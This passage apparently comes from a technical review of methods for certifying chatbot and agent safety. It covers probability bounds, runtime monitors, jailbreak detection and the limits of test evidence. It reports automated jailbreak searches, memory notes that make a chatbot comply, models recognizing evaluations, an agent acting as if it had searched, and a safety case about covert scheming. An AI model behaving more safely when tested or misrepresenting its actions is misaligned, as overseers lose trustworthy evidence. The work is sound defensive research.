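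Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic text, using 300 prompts for each task. The prompts combined ordinary test requests with adversarial instructions. Replies were at most 16 tokens long for the email task and 32 for the others. The researchers call a prompt risky if its violation probability is above 10%, and safe otherwise. The table shows the toxicity results, with the bounds averaged over the 300 prompts.

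| Model | Violation probability | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9–32% | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21–43% | 93 | 74 | 133 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61–100% | 262 | 0 | 38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68–97% | 281 | 1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76–98% | 279 | 1 | 20 |

Given the judge and the settings, these bounds hold with certainty for each prompt, unlike the intervals in C3LLM. They can also show either that a prompt is dangerous or that it is safe, though "safe" here allows up to one toxic reply in ten. For insecure code, 40% to 54% of the prompts remained undecided, depending on the model. Checking a prompt took about two minutes.

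Across the five models, BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky toxicity prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. This does not show that BEAVER outperforms statistical model checking, because the sampling method adds up the exact probabilities of the different replies it draws and uses no confidence interval. Its budget of 2,500 forward passes covers about 78 replies of 32 tokens. If 60 of them were toxic, a Clopper–Pearson interval would place the violation probability above 60% with 95% confidence. BEAVER's advantage is that an unlucky sample cannot make its bounds wrong.

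### Searching for rare harm

BEAVER explores the most likely texts first, which is inefficient when the harmful ones are very unlikely. Nazeri and colleagues direct the search toward harm. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless replies to the prompt from an unrestricted model, and compute the average difference between the two groups in the tested model's activations (the numbers the network passes from layer to layer). They then prioritize partial replies that are fairly probable and whose activations point in the harmful direction. When the judge marks a partial reply as harmful, they add its probability to a running total and stop exploring it, because they assume later text cannot make it harmless.

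The running total is a valid lower bound because it contains only some of the terms in the full sum. If the activations are a poor guide, the search finds less harm and the bound is lower but still correct.

In one test, the researchers asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens. Sampling found no harmful reply and gave an interval from 0 to 5.2% for the probability of one. The guided search gave a lower bound of 4.25 × 10⁻⁷, or about one in 2.4 million. For Microsoft's Phi-4, a similar prompt gave a lower bound of 2.27 × 10⁻¹⁴. If that were the true probability, a sampler would need about 44 trillion replies on average to see one harmful case.

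Such a bound proves that a harmful reply is possible and provides an example that developers can use in training. It is much less useful for estimating how common harm is, because a lower bound of one in 44 trillion is compatible with a true probability of several percent. Most of these tests used a list of forbidden words to identify harmful replies, so a warning that names a listed ingredient would count as harmful.

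The replies could be up to 128 tokens long, four times the longest in the BEAVER tests. A lower bound on the probability of harm can leave out replies the search has not reached, but a useful upper bound has to account for almost all of the probability. As with sampling, it is therefore easier to certify that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

### Harm behind a refusal

In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) used LLMchecker's two limits to measure the harm that greedy tests miss. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test collection. They kept at most two tokens at each of eight steps, so each tree had at most 256 endings, and a language model judged every ending. None of the four models they tested gave a harmful reply under greedy decoding, but the calculated probability of a harmful ending was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for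 two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B.

This is good evidence against greedy tests, but weaker evidence for calculating harm probabilities rather than sampling replies. If 21% of replies are harmful, a sample of twenty will include at least one harmful reply more than 99% of the time. The trees have an advantage over sampling mainly for the other three models, where a thousand sampled replies would contain only two to four harmful ones.

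The coverage guarantee is also limited. With α = 0.99, the trees would keep at least 92% of the probability over eight tokens, but the two-token cap removes this minimum whenever the two most likely tokens have a combined probability below 99%. Eight tokens are too few to contain much harm, so the judge's verdict probably depends on whether the reply has begun to comply.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore checked whether the short trees predict what models write. They combined 30 of the requests with 18 jailbreak templates, sampled 100 replies for each of the 540 combinations, and used a different model to judge them. The rank correlation between calculated and observed harm ranged from 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the model. Choosing the template with the highest calculated probability for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful replies as choosing one at random.

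The trees are thus useful for deciding what to test, but a poor substitute for testing. The researchers also used calculated harm to guide an automated search for jailbreaks. Against a small DeepSeek model, 73% of the searches found a working attack. When the researchers also used calculated harm to choose which attack to submit at the end, only 32% of the searches submitted one that worked.

### From one reply to a conversation

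All four methods need the model's token probabilities. Wadhwa and colleagues note that their method therefore suits open models and developers checking their own systems, but not models that outsiders can reach only through a provider's interface. Sampling remains the practical choice for those models. Calculating from the model's weights also leaves out any filters that a provider adds, and these filters matter a great deal for a product such as Nova Premier. For an open model, leaving them out is arguably a strength, since anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

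A more serious limitation for conversational safety is that the trees leave out the user's turns. Each tree begins with a fixed prompt and ends with one short reply. In principle, a second language model could play the user, and the tree could continue through both sides of the conversation. But ten exchanges of 100 tokens each add up to 1,000 tokens, and a tree that kept 99% of the probability at each token would be guaranteed to cover only 0.004% of the total probability.

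Sampling the long parts and calculating the short ones is more practical, and Wadhwa and colleagues do this for their sets of prompts. They draw 300 prompts from a stated distribution, classify each with BEAVER, and compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the share that BEAVER certifies as risky. In the email task, they found with 95% confidence that, for every model, at least 42% of prompts were risky. They count undecided prompts as not risky, which can only lower the estimate.

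They also apply the idea to reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before the answer. They sample the reasoning and calculate the probabilities for the answer. When the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, the final answer was still risky for 22% of chains in one model and 49% in another, so reading the reasoning alone would have missed the problem.

The same approach could apply to the last reply in a sampled conversation. Suppose the next reply has a 2% chance of being harmful after half of all conversation histories and no chance after the other half, for an average of 1%. If a tester samples the reply and scores it 0 or 1, the score has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. If the tester instead calculates the probability of harm for each sampled history, the variance is 0.0001. Scoring sampled replies would therefore need 99 times as many conversations to estimate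 the average equally precisely. This gain depends on the risk being spread over many histories. If it is concentrated in a few rare ones, the tester still has to draw one of them to discover it.

### Small chains learned from traces

Another way to handle long interactions is to ignore the tokens and keep only the facts that matter for safety, as *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does for AI agents. An expert first lists a few true-or-false statements, such as "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for ten minutes". Each combination of true and false values is a symbolic state, so three statements give at most eight states.

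ProbGuard translates records of past runs (traces) into sequences of these states and counts the transitions. In one example, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and in 31 of those times the stove was on at the next step. The estimated probability of that transition is 31/184, or 16.85%. Some possible transitions may never occur in the traces, so ProbGuard normally adds one imaginary observation to every transition the expert considers possible.

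While the agent is running, the monitor identifies its current state and looks up P=? [ G ¬*unsafe* ], the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from there. PRISM computes these values from the learned chain. If the probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The lookup took less than 50 milliseconds in chains of up to 32 states. Sampling new runs from the current state could also estimate this probability, but it would take far longer because the agent's language model would have to generate every run.

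Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. Without monitoring, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. With warnings whenever the probability of staying safe fell below 0.9, unsafe behavior dropped to 14.1% and task completion to 47.7%. Stopping the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe behavior to 2.6% but also cut task completion to 10.4%.

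The monitor was also tested on a driving simulator that uses no language model. The earliest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but at a threshold that also triggered an alarm on every safe test drive. At a lower threshold that produced no false alarms, warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before a collision.

With enough traces, the method guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that the probability calculated from the learned chain is within a chosen margin of the true chain's probability. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household chains need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. The driving chains need 185 to 1,016 for a narrower guarantee that covers only the property the monitor checks. The experiments used 30 traces per task or scenario, so neither guarantee applies to the chains tested.

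Learning a chain may not save any data when the goal is to certify a single property. For direct sampling with the same margin and confidence, the Okamoto bound gives 185 runs, the same number as in the most favorable driving case. The benefit of the chain is that it gives a probability from every state, not just from the start.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) translates an agent's inputs and outputs into events and learns from them as the agent runs, whereas ProbGuard does not update its chain during deployment. AgentGuard uses a Markov decision process, which can represent choices as well as chance, and checks its properties in real time. A model checker can compute the highest and lowest probability of failure over all possible choices in such a process. Continual learning helps when an agent's behavior changes, but it does not help if the states leave out something important.

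### When one state covers two histories

A symbolic state treats every history that leads to it as equivalent. Suppose that in half of all conversations, the user has persuaded a chatbot to play a character who follows no rules. Each reply in those conversations has a 40% chance of being harmful, while no reply in the others is harmful. The tester records only whether any harm has occurred so far, so all conversations without harm share one state.

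The learned chain is wrong even with unlimited traces of ten exchanges. On average, a conversation has 6.24 exchanges that begin before any harm has occurred, and 49.7% of conversations turn harmful, so the chain gives the next reply a 0.497/6.24, or 8%, chance of being harmful. The true figure is 40% in a role-play conversation and zero in any other. A monitor that uses this chain therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of five in role-play conversations and reports a risk that doesn't exist in the others.

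The errors add up over longer conversations. The chain predicts that 56% of conversations will turn harmful within ten exchanges, while the correct figure is 50%. It predicts 81% within twenty exchanges, but the correct figure is still 50% because nearly all the role-play conversations have turned harmful by the tenth.

Collecting more traces does not help, because the error comes from the choice of states. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover this kind of error. The tester could add the statement "the chatbot is playing a character", which would separate the two histories and correct the probabilities. But someone has to think of the statement, and a judge has to recognize when it is true. Each new statement can also double the number of states, which leaves fewer traces for each. Using the full history as the state would remove the error, but full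 histories almost never repeat. Direct sampling avoids this trade-off because it scores complete conversations without summarizing the history.

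## The case that test conversations cannot certify deployment

Scoring complete conversations avoids the errors caused by a badly chosen state, but it measures only the conversations that the tester draws. Sceptics about certification can accept all the statistics and still object that the resulting bound applies to the test, and that extending it to deployment requires assumptions the test does not check. This argument predates language models and comes from research on software for aircraft and nuclear plants.

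### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of flight. They asked what an observer can conclude when a program has run for t₀ hours without failing. Suppose failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, and the observer initially treats all rates as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, each rate has a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging over the rates gives

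P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this is one half. A program that has run for a thousand hours without failing therefore has only even odds of running for another thousand. For even odds of surviving 10⁹ hours, the observer would first have to see 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 114,000 years.

The same reasoning applies to conversations. If all violation probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally plausible before testing, then after n clean conversations the next m will also be clean with probability (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 738 clean conversations, the chance that the next 738 are clean is just over 50%, and the chance that the next 100,000 are clean is 0.7%.

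Littlewood and Strigini concede that an observer who knows nothing in advance is unrealistic. Prior knowledge can support a stronger conclusion, but then most of the confidence comes from that knowledge. In one of their examples, software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, and it has run for a thousand hours in testing without a failure. To conclude that it meets the requirement, the observer must have believed before the test that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. A developer's track record rarely justifies such a belief. If a method has produced five safe products out of five, a similar calculation gives a probability of 6/7 that the next one will be safe, assuming that it resembles the old ones.

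Fixing the failures found in testing brings diminishing returns. In data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to rule this out except by observing another long run without failures. This is a serious problem for language models because retraining can change a model's replies to many prompts at once.

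### From a rate to a number of violations

These limits matter less for modest targets. About 3,000 conversations without a violation can show with 95% confidence that the violation probability is at most 0.001. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also reject the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴, that other researchers had attributed to them. They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

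But a risk of 0.001 is small only for a single conversation. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) notes that expected failures grow in proportion to use. At this risk, the expected number of violations in 100 million conversations is 100,000. That number is the same even if the violations cluster among a few users, although the actual number then varies more.

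Whether 100,000 violations are acceptable depends on the property. A company might tolerate that many rude replies, but not that many sets of instructions for making a pathogen. Limiting the expected number to one would require a violation probability of at most 10⁻⁸. Showing this by sampling would take about 300 million test conversations without a violation, three times as many conversations as the deployment would contain.

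Littlewood and Strigini note in their 2011 article that faster computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. The main sources of doubt are then the test harness, which supplies the inputs, and the test oracle, which decides whether each output is correct, rather than the number of runs. For a chatbot, the harness is the user model and the oracle is the judge.

### Milestones and what a failure erases

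Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe a dangerous task as a chain of k milestones that an AI agent must pass in order. In the audit, testers place the agent in a prepared state at the start of each milestone and record whether it succeeds. In deployment, the agent has B attempts in total, each at a single milestone.

The agent moves to the next milestone if it succeeds and returns to its last checkpoint if it fails, losing its progress in the current segment of the chain. If there are no checkpoints, the whole chain is one segment and every failure returns the agent to the beginning (full reset). If there is a checkpoint after every milestone, the agent loses only the failed attempt and keeps every milestone it has reached (full retention).

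Let pᵢ be the probability of success at milestone i. The researchers prove that the probability P of completing the task within B attempts satisfies

P ≤ C(B − k + a, a) · ∏ pᵢ.

Here a is the number of segments the tester includes in the calculation, and the product covers the milestones in those segments. C(n, a) is the number of ways to choose a items from n. To finish a segment, the agent must have an unbroken run of successes through it. C(B − k + a, a) counts the possible timings of these runs. Each timing has probability at most ∏ pᵢ, and adding up these probabilities gives the bound.

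With four milestones and ten attempts, full reset gives a = 1 and 7 possible timings, because the final run of four successes can start at any of the first seven attempts. Full retention gives a = 4 and C(10, 4) = 210 possible timings, because the four successes can fall anywhere among the ten attempts.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply this to the published record of a 2024 evaluation, in which two early Gemini models failed all ten tests at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts can be allowed if the probability of completing the task must be at most 1%, with 97.5% confidence. If each test had an 8.8% chance of success, there would be a 2.5% chance that all forty failed. Among the success rates that the record does not rule out at that confidence level, 8.8% at every milestone gives the highest bound. The product of the four probabilities is then 0.088⁴, or about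 0.00006. Under full reset, the bound for B attempts is (B − 3) × 0.00006, which stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

If the agent keeps all its progress after a failure, the same forty failures support only 10 attempts by exact calculation, or 9 by the general bound. An agent that succeeds 8.8% of the time and keeps its progress would have a more than 99.9% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. The test record is the same whether the agent keeps or loses its progress, so the tester has to learn from the deployed system what a failure erases.

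After a refusal, chat products can let users regenerate the reply, which keeps the earlier conversation, or start a new chat, which erases it. Suppose a user needs four replies in a row to reach a forbidden answer, and the chatbot gives each one with probability 5%. If the user can generate 50 replies in total, the chance of getting all four is about 24% by regenerating and less than 0.03% by starting new chats. A user who argues with the refusal in the same chat has a chance somewhere in between, because the earlier replies remain but so does the refusal. A certificate for repeated attempts therefore has to state what the product lets users do after a refusal. The C3LLM tests send each question only once, so they do not measure the effect of regenerating replies.

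### The conditions and the transport assumption

The bound applies to deployed agents that adapt, remember earlier attempts or get help from users, as long as three conditions hold.

1. The agent moves through the chain only as described. It cannot skip a milestone, take another route to the goal or keep progress that a failure should erase.
2. Every attempt uses up one unit of the budget.
3. After every possible history, the next attempt succeeds with a probability no higher than pᵢ for that milestone.

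The third condition must hold for each history separately, not just on average. To see why, suppose a task has two milestones and the agent keeps its progress. A hidden variable equals one with probability r and stays fixed throughout a deployment. Every attempt succeeds if the variable equals one and fails otherwise. For example, 1% of users might have saved a note in a chatbot's memory that makes it comply with everything, while the chatbot refuses everyone else.

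A tester who tries each milestone with a new randomly chosen user finds a success rate of r, or one in 100, at both milestones. Multiplying the two rates gives r², or one in 10,000. But anyone who passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second, so the true probability of completing the task in two attempts is r. With four milestones, the product would be one in 100 million, but the true probability would still be one in 100 if the user has at least four attempts.

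Unlike testing the stages separately, sampling complete conversations gives the right answer in this example, since 1% of them would end in a violation. But the tester still has to assume that users with such a note are no more common in deployment than in the sample.

The audit measures each pᵢ from prepared states. The transport assumption is that these values also satisfy the third condition in deployment. This assumption can fail if the prepared states are unrepresentative, the attempts have a common cause, or the agent improves with practice.

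### Evidence on whether the conditions hold

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the first condition on ten tasks with two older OpenAI models. They estimated the success rate at each milestone from 100 samples, multiplied the rates and compared the product with the results of 100 complete runs. When a run counted as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true rate was outside the 97.5% interval for just one task. When any correct final answer counted, the true rate was outside the interval for seven tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated success. They had chosen tasks whose steps depended on one another, which should have favored the method. A user with a harmful goal can change topic or combine partial answers, so a conversation probably allows even more routes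 to the goal.

For the third condition, the state in which a test begins matters a great deal. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), all seven models tested were safer after completing ordinary tasks in the same conversation. Llama-3.1-8B had a safety rate of 5.7% at the start of a conversation and 57.8% after twenty such tasks. A tester who began each test after twenty ordinary tasks would therefore find unsafe behavior in about 42% of cases, compared with 94% in a fresh conversation.

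Starting every test with an empty conversation does not solve the problem. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) examines users who keep pursuing the same harmful goal, and finds that strong safety on the first turn does not guarantee safety later. So a long history can make a model safer or more dangerous, depending on what it contains.

Angell and colleagues rewrote harmful queries 25 times each and found that rewording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. They also report that estimates for many queries can accurately predict the risk on new ones. This supports extrapolating to other queries from the same distribution, but it doesn't show that a different group of users would send queries from that distribution.

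In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI compared test results with behavior in deployment. They gave a new model the opening parts of real conversations with an earlier model and had it write the next reply. After release, they checked how often the new model misbehaved in real use. Most of their predictions were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for a behavior in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and observed 35.2, about 21 times as many.

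This error came mainly from differences between the test software and the real product. Without them, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. These results count against the strongest sceptical position, because they show that a developer can measure how well test results carry over to deployment and can often predict the rates of common misbehavior reasonably well. But a 21-fold error could turn an acceptable risk into an unacceptable one, and a confidence interval computed before release does not allow for it. The method also needs enough data to observe the behavior. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

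Models can also often recognize conventional tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior, it identified between 98.9% and 100% of those from conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Recognizing a test does not prove that a model behaves differently in one. But if it does behave more safely in tests, the transport assumption fails and the results overstate its safety in deployment.

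### When conditional certificates are acceptable

A defender of certification can reply that all engineering certificates depend on assumptions. The load limit of a bridge assumes that the steel matches its specification, and a proof about a program applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. If unproven assumptions ruled out certification, nothing could be certified. This is a good reply to anyone who demands certainty, but it doesn't show that the assumptions behind a particular chatbot certificate are reasonable.

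Engineers can design a bridge for more weight than it will ever carry, and this margin absorbs small errors in their assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, and that small changes in its input can cause abrupt changes in its output. The large effects of rewording suggest that language models have the same problem. A small error in the user model may therefore make the risk estimate very wrong.

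One way to deal with this is to include the doubt about the assumptions in the risk estimate. Littlewood and Strigini describe a conservative rule that treats the system as failing whenever an assumption is false. If A is the event that all the assumptions hold and p is the violation probability in that case, then

overall risk ≤ P(A) · p + (1 − P(A)).

With p = 0.001 and 95% confidence in the assumptions, this gives 5.1%. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the assumptions, so reducing p further would hardly help. To bring the total below 0.2%, an auditor would need to be 99.9% sure of the assumptions.

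The rule is conservative, because a false assumption rarely means that every conversation ends in harm. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. If the risk were at most 21 times higher when the assumptions failed, the total risk would be about 0.2%, even with only 95% confidence in the assumptions. But data from a few OpenAI releases cannot establish that future errors will stay below that limit.

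The conditions are acceptable only if they are specific enough for someone to notice when they fail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) shows that a published argument can fall short of this. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers could not tell whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They recommend that such a document state how long it remains valid and what observed behavior would make it invalid. A conversational certificate could become invalid, for example, if the number of regenerated replies rose above the level assumed in the test.

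The operator can also enforce some conditions instead of assuming them. A limit on attempts per user caps the budget B, provided users cannot easily open new accounts. Removing the option to regenerate a reply after a refusal brings the product closer to full reset, although users could still rephrase their request in the same chat. The third condition is harder to enforce because it covers every possible history, but the operator can at least compare violation rates in deployment with those in the test.

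Developers of autonomous vehicles have a more gradual approach called "confidence bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how a company begins with a limited deployment and expands it as evidence of safe operation accumulates. A chatbot could similarly start with a small group of users, so that the early evidence comes from real use and depends less on simulated users. But this group might differ from later users, and a small deployment is unlikely to reveal very rare harms.

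Evidence from an old setting has some value after the conditions of use change, but only a limited amount. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) calculates this for a vehicle that moves to a new environment, starting from a 90% belief that the new environment is no more dangerous than the old one. With 200 failure-free scenarios in the new environment and no earlier evidence, confidence in the vehicle's safety is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old environment raises it to 89.9%, but more testing there cannot raise it further. This limit depends on the initial beliefs, including the belief about how the two environments compare.

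## Whether conversational safety can be written as a checkable property

A certificate puts an upper bound on the probability that a conversation violates a property, so someone first has to write the property down. Policies are written in ordinary language, but a model checker needs a formula built from statements that are true or false at each turn. The certificate is relevant to safety only to the extent that the formula and its statements describe safe conversation.

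### From a policy sentence to a formula

Suppose a clinic's policy reads, "The chatbot must not reveal test results until the patient has consented." The tester first chooses the facts, here *disclosure* (this reply reveals a result) and *consented* (the patient has agreed, now or earlier). The policy then becomes G≤T (*disclosure* → *consented*), where the arrow means "if … then" and T is the horizon. Most of the work is in defining the facts. The tester must decide, for example, whether "your results are nothing to worry about" reveals a result, and whether consent to hear one result covers the next.

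The table shows this pattern and three other common ones.

| Policy | Formula | A turn violates it if |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful reply within T turns | G≤T ¬*harm* | the reply is harmful |
| No disclosure until consent | G≤T (*disclosure* → *consented*) | the reply reveals private data and the user has not yet agreed |
| Every crisis message gets help at once | G≤T (*crisis* → *help*) | the user describes a crisis and the reply offers no help |
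| No later compliance with a request once refused | G≤T (*compliance* → ¬*refused before*) | the reply fulfills a request that an earlier reply refused |

*Consented* and *refused before* describe what has happened so far, but they are legitimate facts about a turn because the state of a conversation includes its whole history. They also let the tester detect every violation at a single turn and stop the conversation there. *CaMeLoT* (2026) presents a tool that checks an AI agent's plan before the agent carries it out. It also uses facts about earlier events, in its case to require confirmation before a risky action.

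Small differences between formulas can change which conversations pass. One of the templates in *CaMeLoT* requires that one action eventually follow another. If the crisis policy used it, a chatbot could wait until the tenth turn to mention a helpline. For refusals, a tester might write G (*refused* → X G ¬*compliance*), meaning that after a refusal, no later reply complies. But under the usual rules for finite conversations, X ("next") is false at the last turn because there is no next turn, so a refusal in the tenth of ten turns would count as a violation. The version in the table avoids this problem, but it still requires a judge to recognize a reworded request as the same one, and it forbids a chatbot from complying after a user explains that the request was harmless.

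Software can translate policies into formulas, but a well-formed formula may have the wrong meaning. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) translates each formula back into English to compare it with the original, and also checks whether repeated translations agree. The method rejects doubtful formulas and limits the average rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In one of the logics tested, each check alone scored 0.63 to 0.66 at telling wrong formulas from right ones, on a scale where chance is 0.5. An audit may depend on a single formula, and a limit on the average error rate over many translations doesn't show that this one is right. Experts should therefore read the formula and test it on conversations that ought to pass or fail.

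### Why the horizon must be finite

Without a limit on conversation length, no finite transcript can prove that harm never occurs or disprove that help will eventually come. A guarantee against harm in conversations of any length would also usually be false, because even a small constant risk per reply makes harm almost certain in a long enough conversation.

### Probability bounds inside a conversation

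The property P≥0.99 [ G≤10 ¬*harm* ] limits only the overall share of conversations that turn harmful, so it can hold even when a few situations are very dangerous. Suppose 2% of conversations reach a point where the next reply has a 40% chance of being harmful, and no other reply is harmful. Only 0.8% of conversations turn harmful, so the property holds, although users who reach that point face a 40% risk.

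A nested property places a second probability bound inside the first:

P≥0.99 [ G≤10 P≥0.99 [ X ¬*harm* ] ].

This requires that, in at least 99% of conversations, the chance of the next reply being harmful never exceeds 1% within the first ten turns. The example fails this requirement. A stricter version would apply the 1% limit to every reachable conversation history, but sampling cannot establish that because it covers only some of those histories.

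A tester can check the nested property by replaying histories. After each turn of a sampled conversation, the tester restores the history, including anything the product has stored in memory, and samples the next exchange many times. If all 300 replies are harmless, the probability of harm at that point is at most 1%, with 95% confidence. For 300 conversations of ten turns, this takes 300 × 10 × 300 = 900,000 replies, compared with 3,000 for the conversations themselves. The 95% confidence applies to each of the 3,000 histories separately. To have 95% confidence in all the verdicts at once, the tester needs about 1,095 harmless replies per history using a simple correction, or 3.3 million in total.

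### Properties that compare conversations

Equal treatment is not a property of any single conversation. It requires, for example, that users of two nationalities be about equally likely to get help in a crisis. Wang, Nalluri and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, developed a logic for such comparisons. One of their examples comes from computer security, where an outsider should be about as likely to see a given output whatever the value of a secret input. If nationality takes the place of the secret and help takes the place of the output, the requirement becomes

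| P_A [ G≤10 (*crisis* → *help*) ] − P_B [ G≤10 (*crisis* → *help*) ] | ≤ 0.05,

where A and B are the conversation distributions for the two groups. LLMCert-B also compares users, but its detector looks for bias within each pair of replies, whereas this formula compares overall rates.

The tester has to sample both groups, and the errors in the two estimates add up. Estimating the difference to within 0.05 with 95% confidence requires 3,506 conversations per group under the Okamoto bound, compared with 738 for a single rate with the same margin. Wang, Nalluri and colleagues instead use a test that, like the one by Younes and Simmons, can stop early when the true difference is far from the limit.

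### SpecGuard: ten formulas for jailbreaks

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, wrote a set of formulas for jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, along with a monitor that checks transcripts against them. It uses 15 facts:

- Two describe the history: the conversation has an active harmful context, and an earlier turn established the goal that the user now refers to.
- Six describe the user's message: it pursues a harmful goal, asks for practical steps, uses an evasion tactic, asks the model to continue, makes the request more specific or committed, or refers to an earlier goal.
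- Seven describe the reply: it has substantive content, gives procedural detail, names a specific method, enables action, contains harmful content tailored to a target, helps partially, or effectively refuses.

None of these facts is a judgment such as "the reply is unsafe". If one were, the formula would only repeat the output of the classifier that supplied it.

To find the facts, the monitor runs 52 fixed text-matching rules for Chinese and English, and six more rules link evidence across turns. It uses no language model. Ten temporal formulas then describe forbidden patterns, four within a single turn and six across two consecutive turns. One of the latter is

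F ( *harmful goal* ∧ X ( *continuation* ∧ *detailed help* ) ).

The formula matches if the user pursues a harmful goal and, in the next turn, asks the model to continue and gets detailed help. A reply counts as detailed help if it has substantive content and at least one kind of harmful detail, but no effective refusal. Every formula requires some evidence from the model's replies, so a harmful request alone never triggers an alarm.

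Another formula matches exchanges in which the model refuses a request, then gives detailed help when the user asks again in the next turn. This is narrower than the refusal pattern in the table above. It misses exchanges in which the user changes the subject for one turn before asking again, although one of the other formulas might catch them.

The program compiles each formula into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads the facts for each turn. For the continuation formula, the automaton works as follows:

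1. It stays in its starting state until the user pursues a harmful goal, then moves to a pending state.
2. If the next turn contains both a continuation request and detailed help, it moves to a violation state and stays there.
3. Otherwise it returns to the starting state, unless the user has pursued a harmful goal again, in which case it remains pending.

Li and colleagues prove that each automaton reaches its violation state exactly when the facts match the formula. The monitor can check a reply before releasing it, or audit a finished conversation. For each alarm, it records the formula, the turns, the facts and the text that supports them, so someone else can replay the decision. In a test on 5,000 random sequences of facts, 995 raised alarms, and all 1,652 resulting records replayed correctly. Replay shows that the verdict follows from the facts, but it doesn't check whether the text-matching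 rules identified those facts correctly.

The next table shows the detection results. The last column gives the highest detection rate among four guard models (language models trained to classify messages as safe or unsafe), with that model's false-alarm rate in parentheses.

| Test set | Conversations | Detected | False alarms | Best guard model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 3,602 | 98.4% | 2.8% | 62.7% (3.0%) |
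| SafeDialBench, English | 3,639 | 96.9% | 10.7% | 48.8% (0.9%) |
| SafeMTData, English | 2,834 | 90.7% | 3.6% | 58.3% (6.5%) |

The guard models saw each turn separately, which put them at a disadvantage in a test of multi-turn attacks. Temporal order accounts for only part of SpecGuard's lead. On the English SafeDialBench, the four single-turn formulas alone caught about 88% of the violations, and the six formulas that span two turns added 172 correct detections and 14 false alarms. SafeMTData labels whole attack attempts as positive, even if the model refuses at the end, so a detection there does not necessarily mean that the model gave a harmful reply.

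Li and colleagues know of no earlier formal rules for multi-turn jailbreaks. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes another tool, TemporalGuard, that also treats a conversation as a sequence of facts and checks it against temporal safety policies. According to the survey, such logics cannot count, so they cannot directly express a cap on the rate of false alarms over a moving window.

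SpecGuard checks conversations that have already taken place and gives no probability for future ones. It could serve as the judge in statistical model checking, but most of the violations it counted would be false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations contain a violation. At its detection and false-alarm rates on the English SafeDialBench, SpecGuard would raise about 97 correct alarms and 10,700 false ones.

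### How judge errors change the estimate

The same problem affects any imperfect judge. Let p be the true violation probability. The judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a conversation that violates the property, and its specificity is the probability that it passes one that doesn't. A share p of conversations are violations, and the judge flags a fraction of them equal to its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags a fraction (1 − specificity) of the remaining 1 − p. Therefore

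observed rate = p · sensitivity + (1 − p) · (1 − specificity).

For p = 0.001, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, the observed rate is 0.0009 + 0.00999, or about 0.0109. This is almost 11 times the true rate, and 92% of the flagged conversations are harmless. A completely safe chatbot would still appear to fail 1% of the time.

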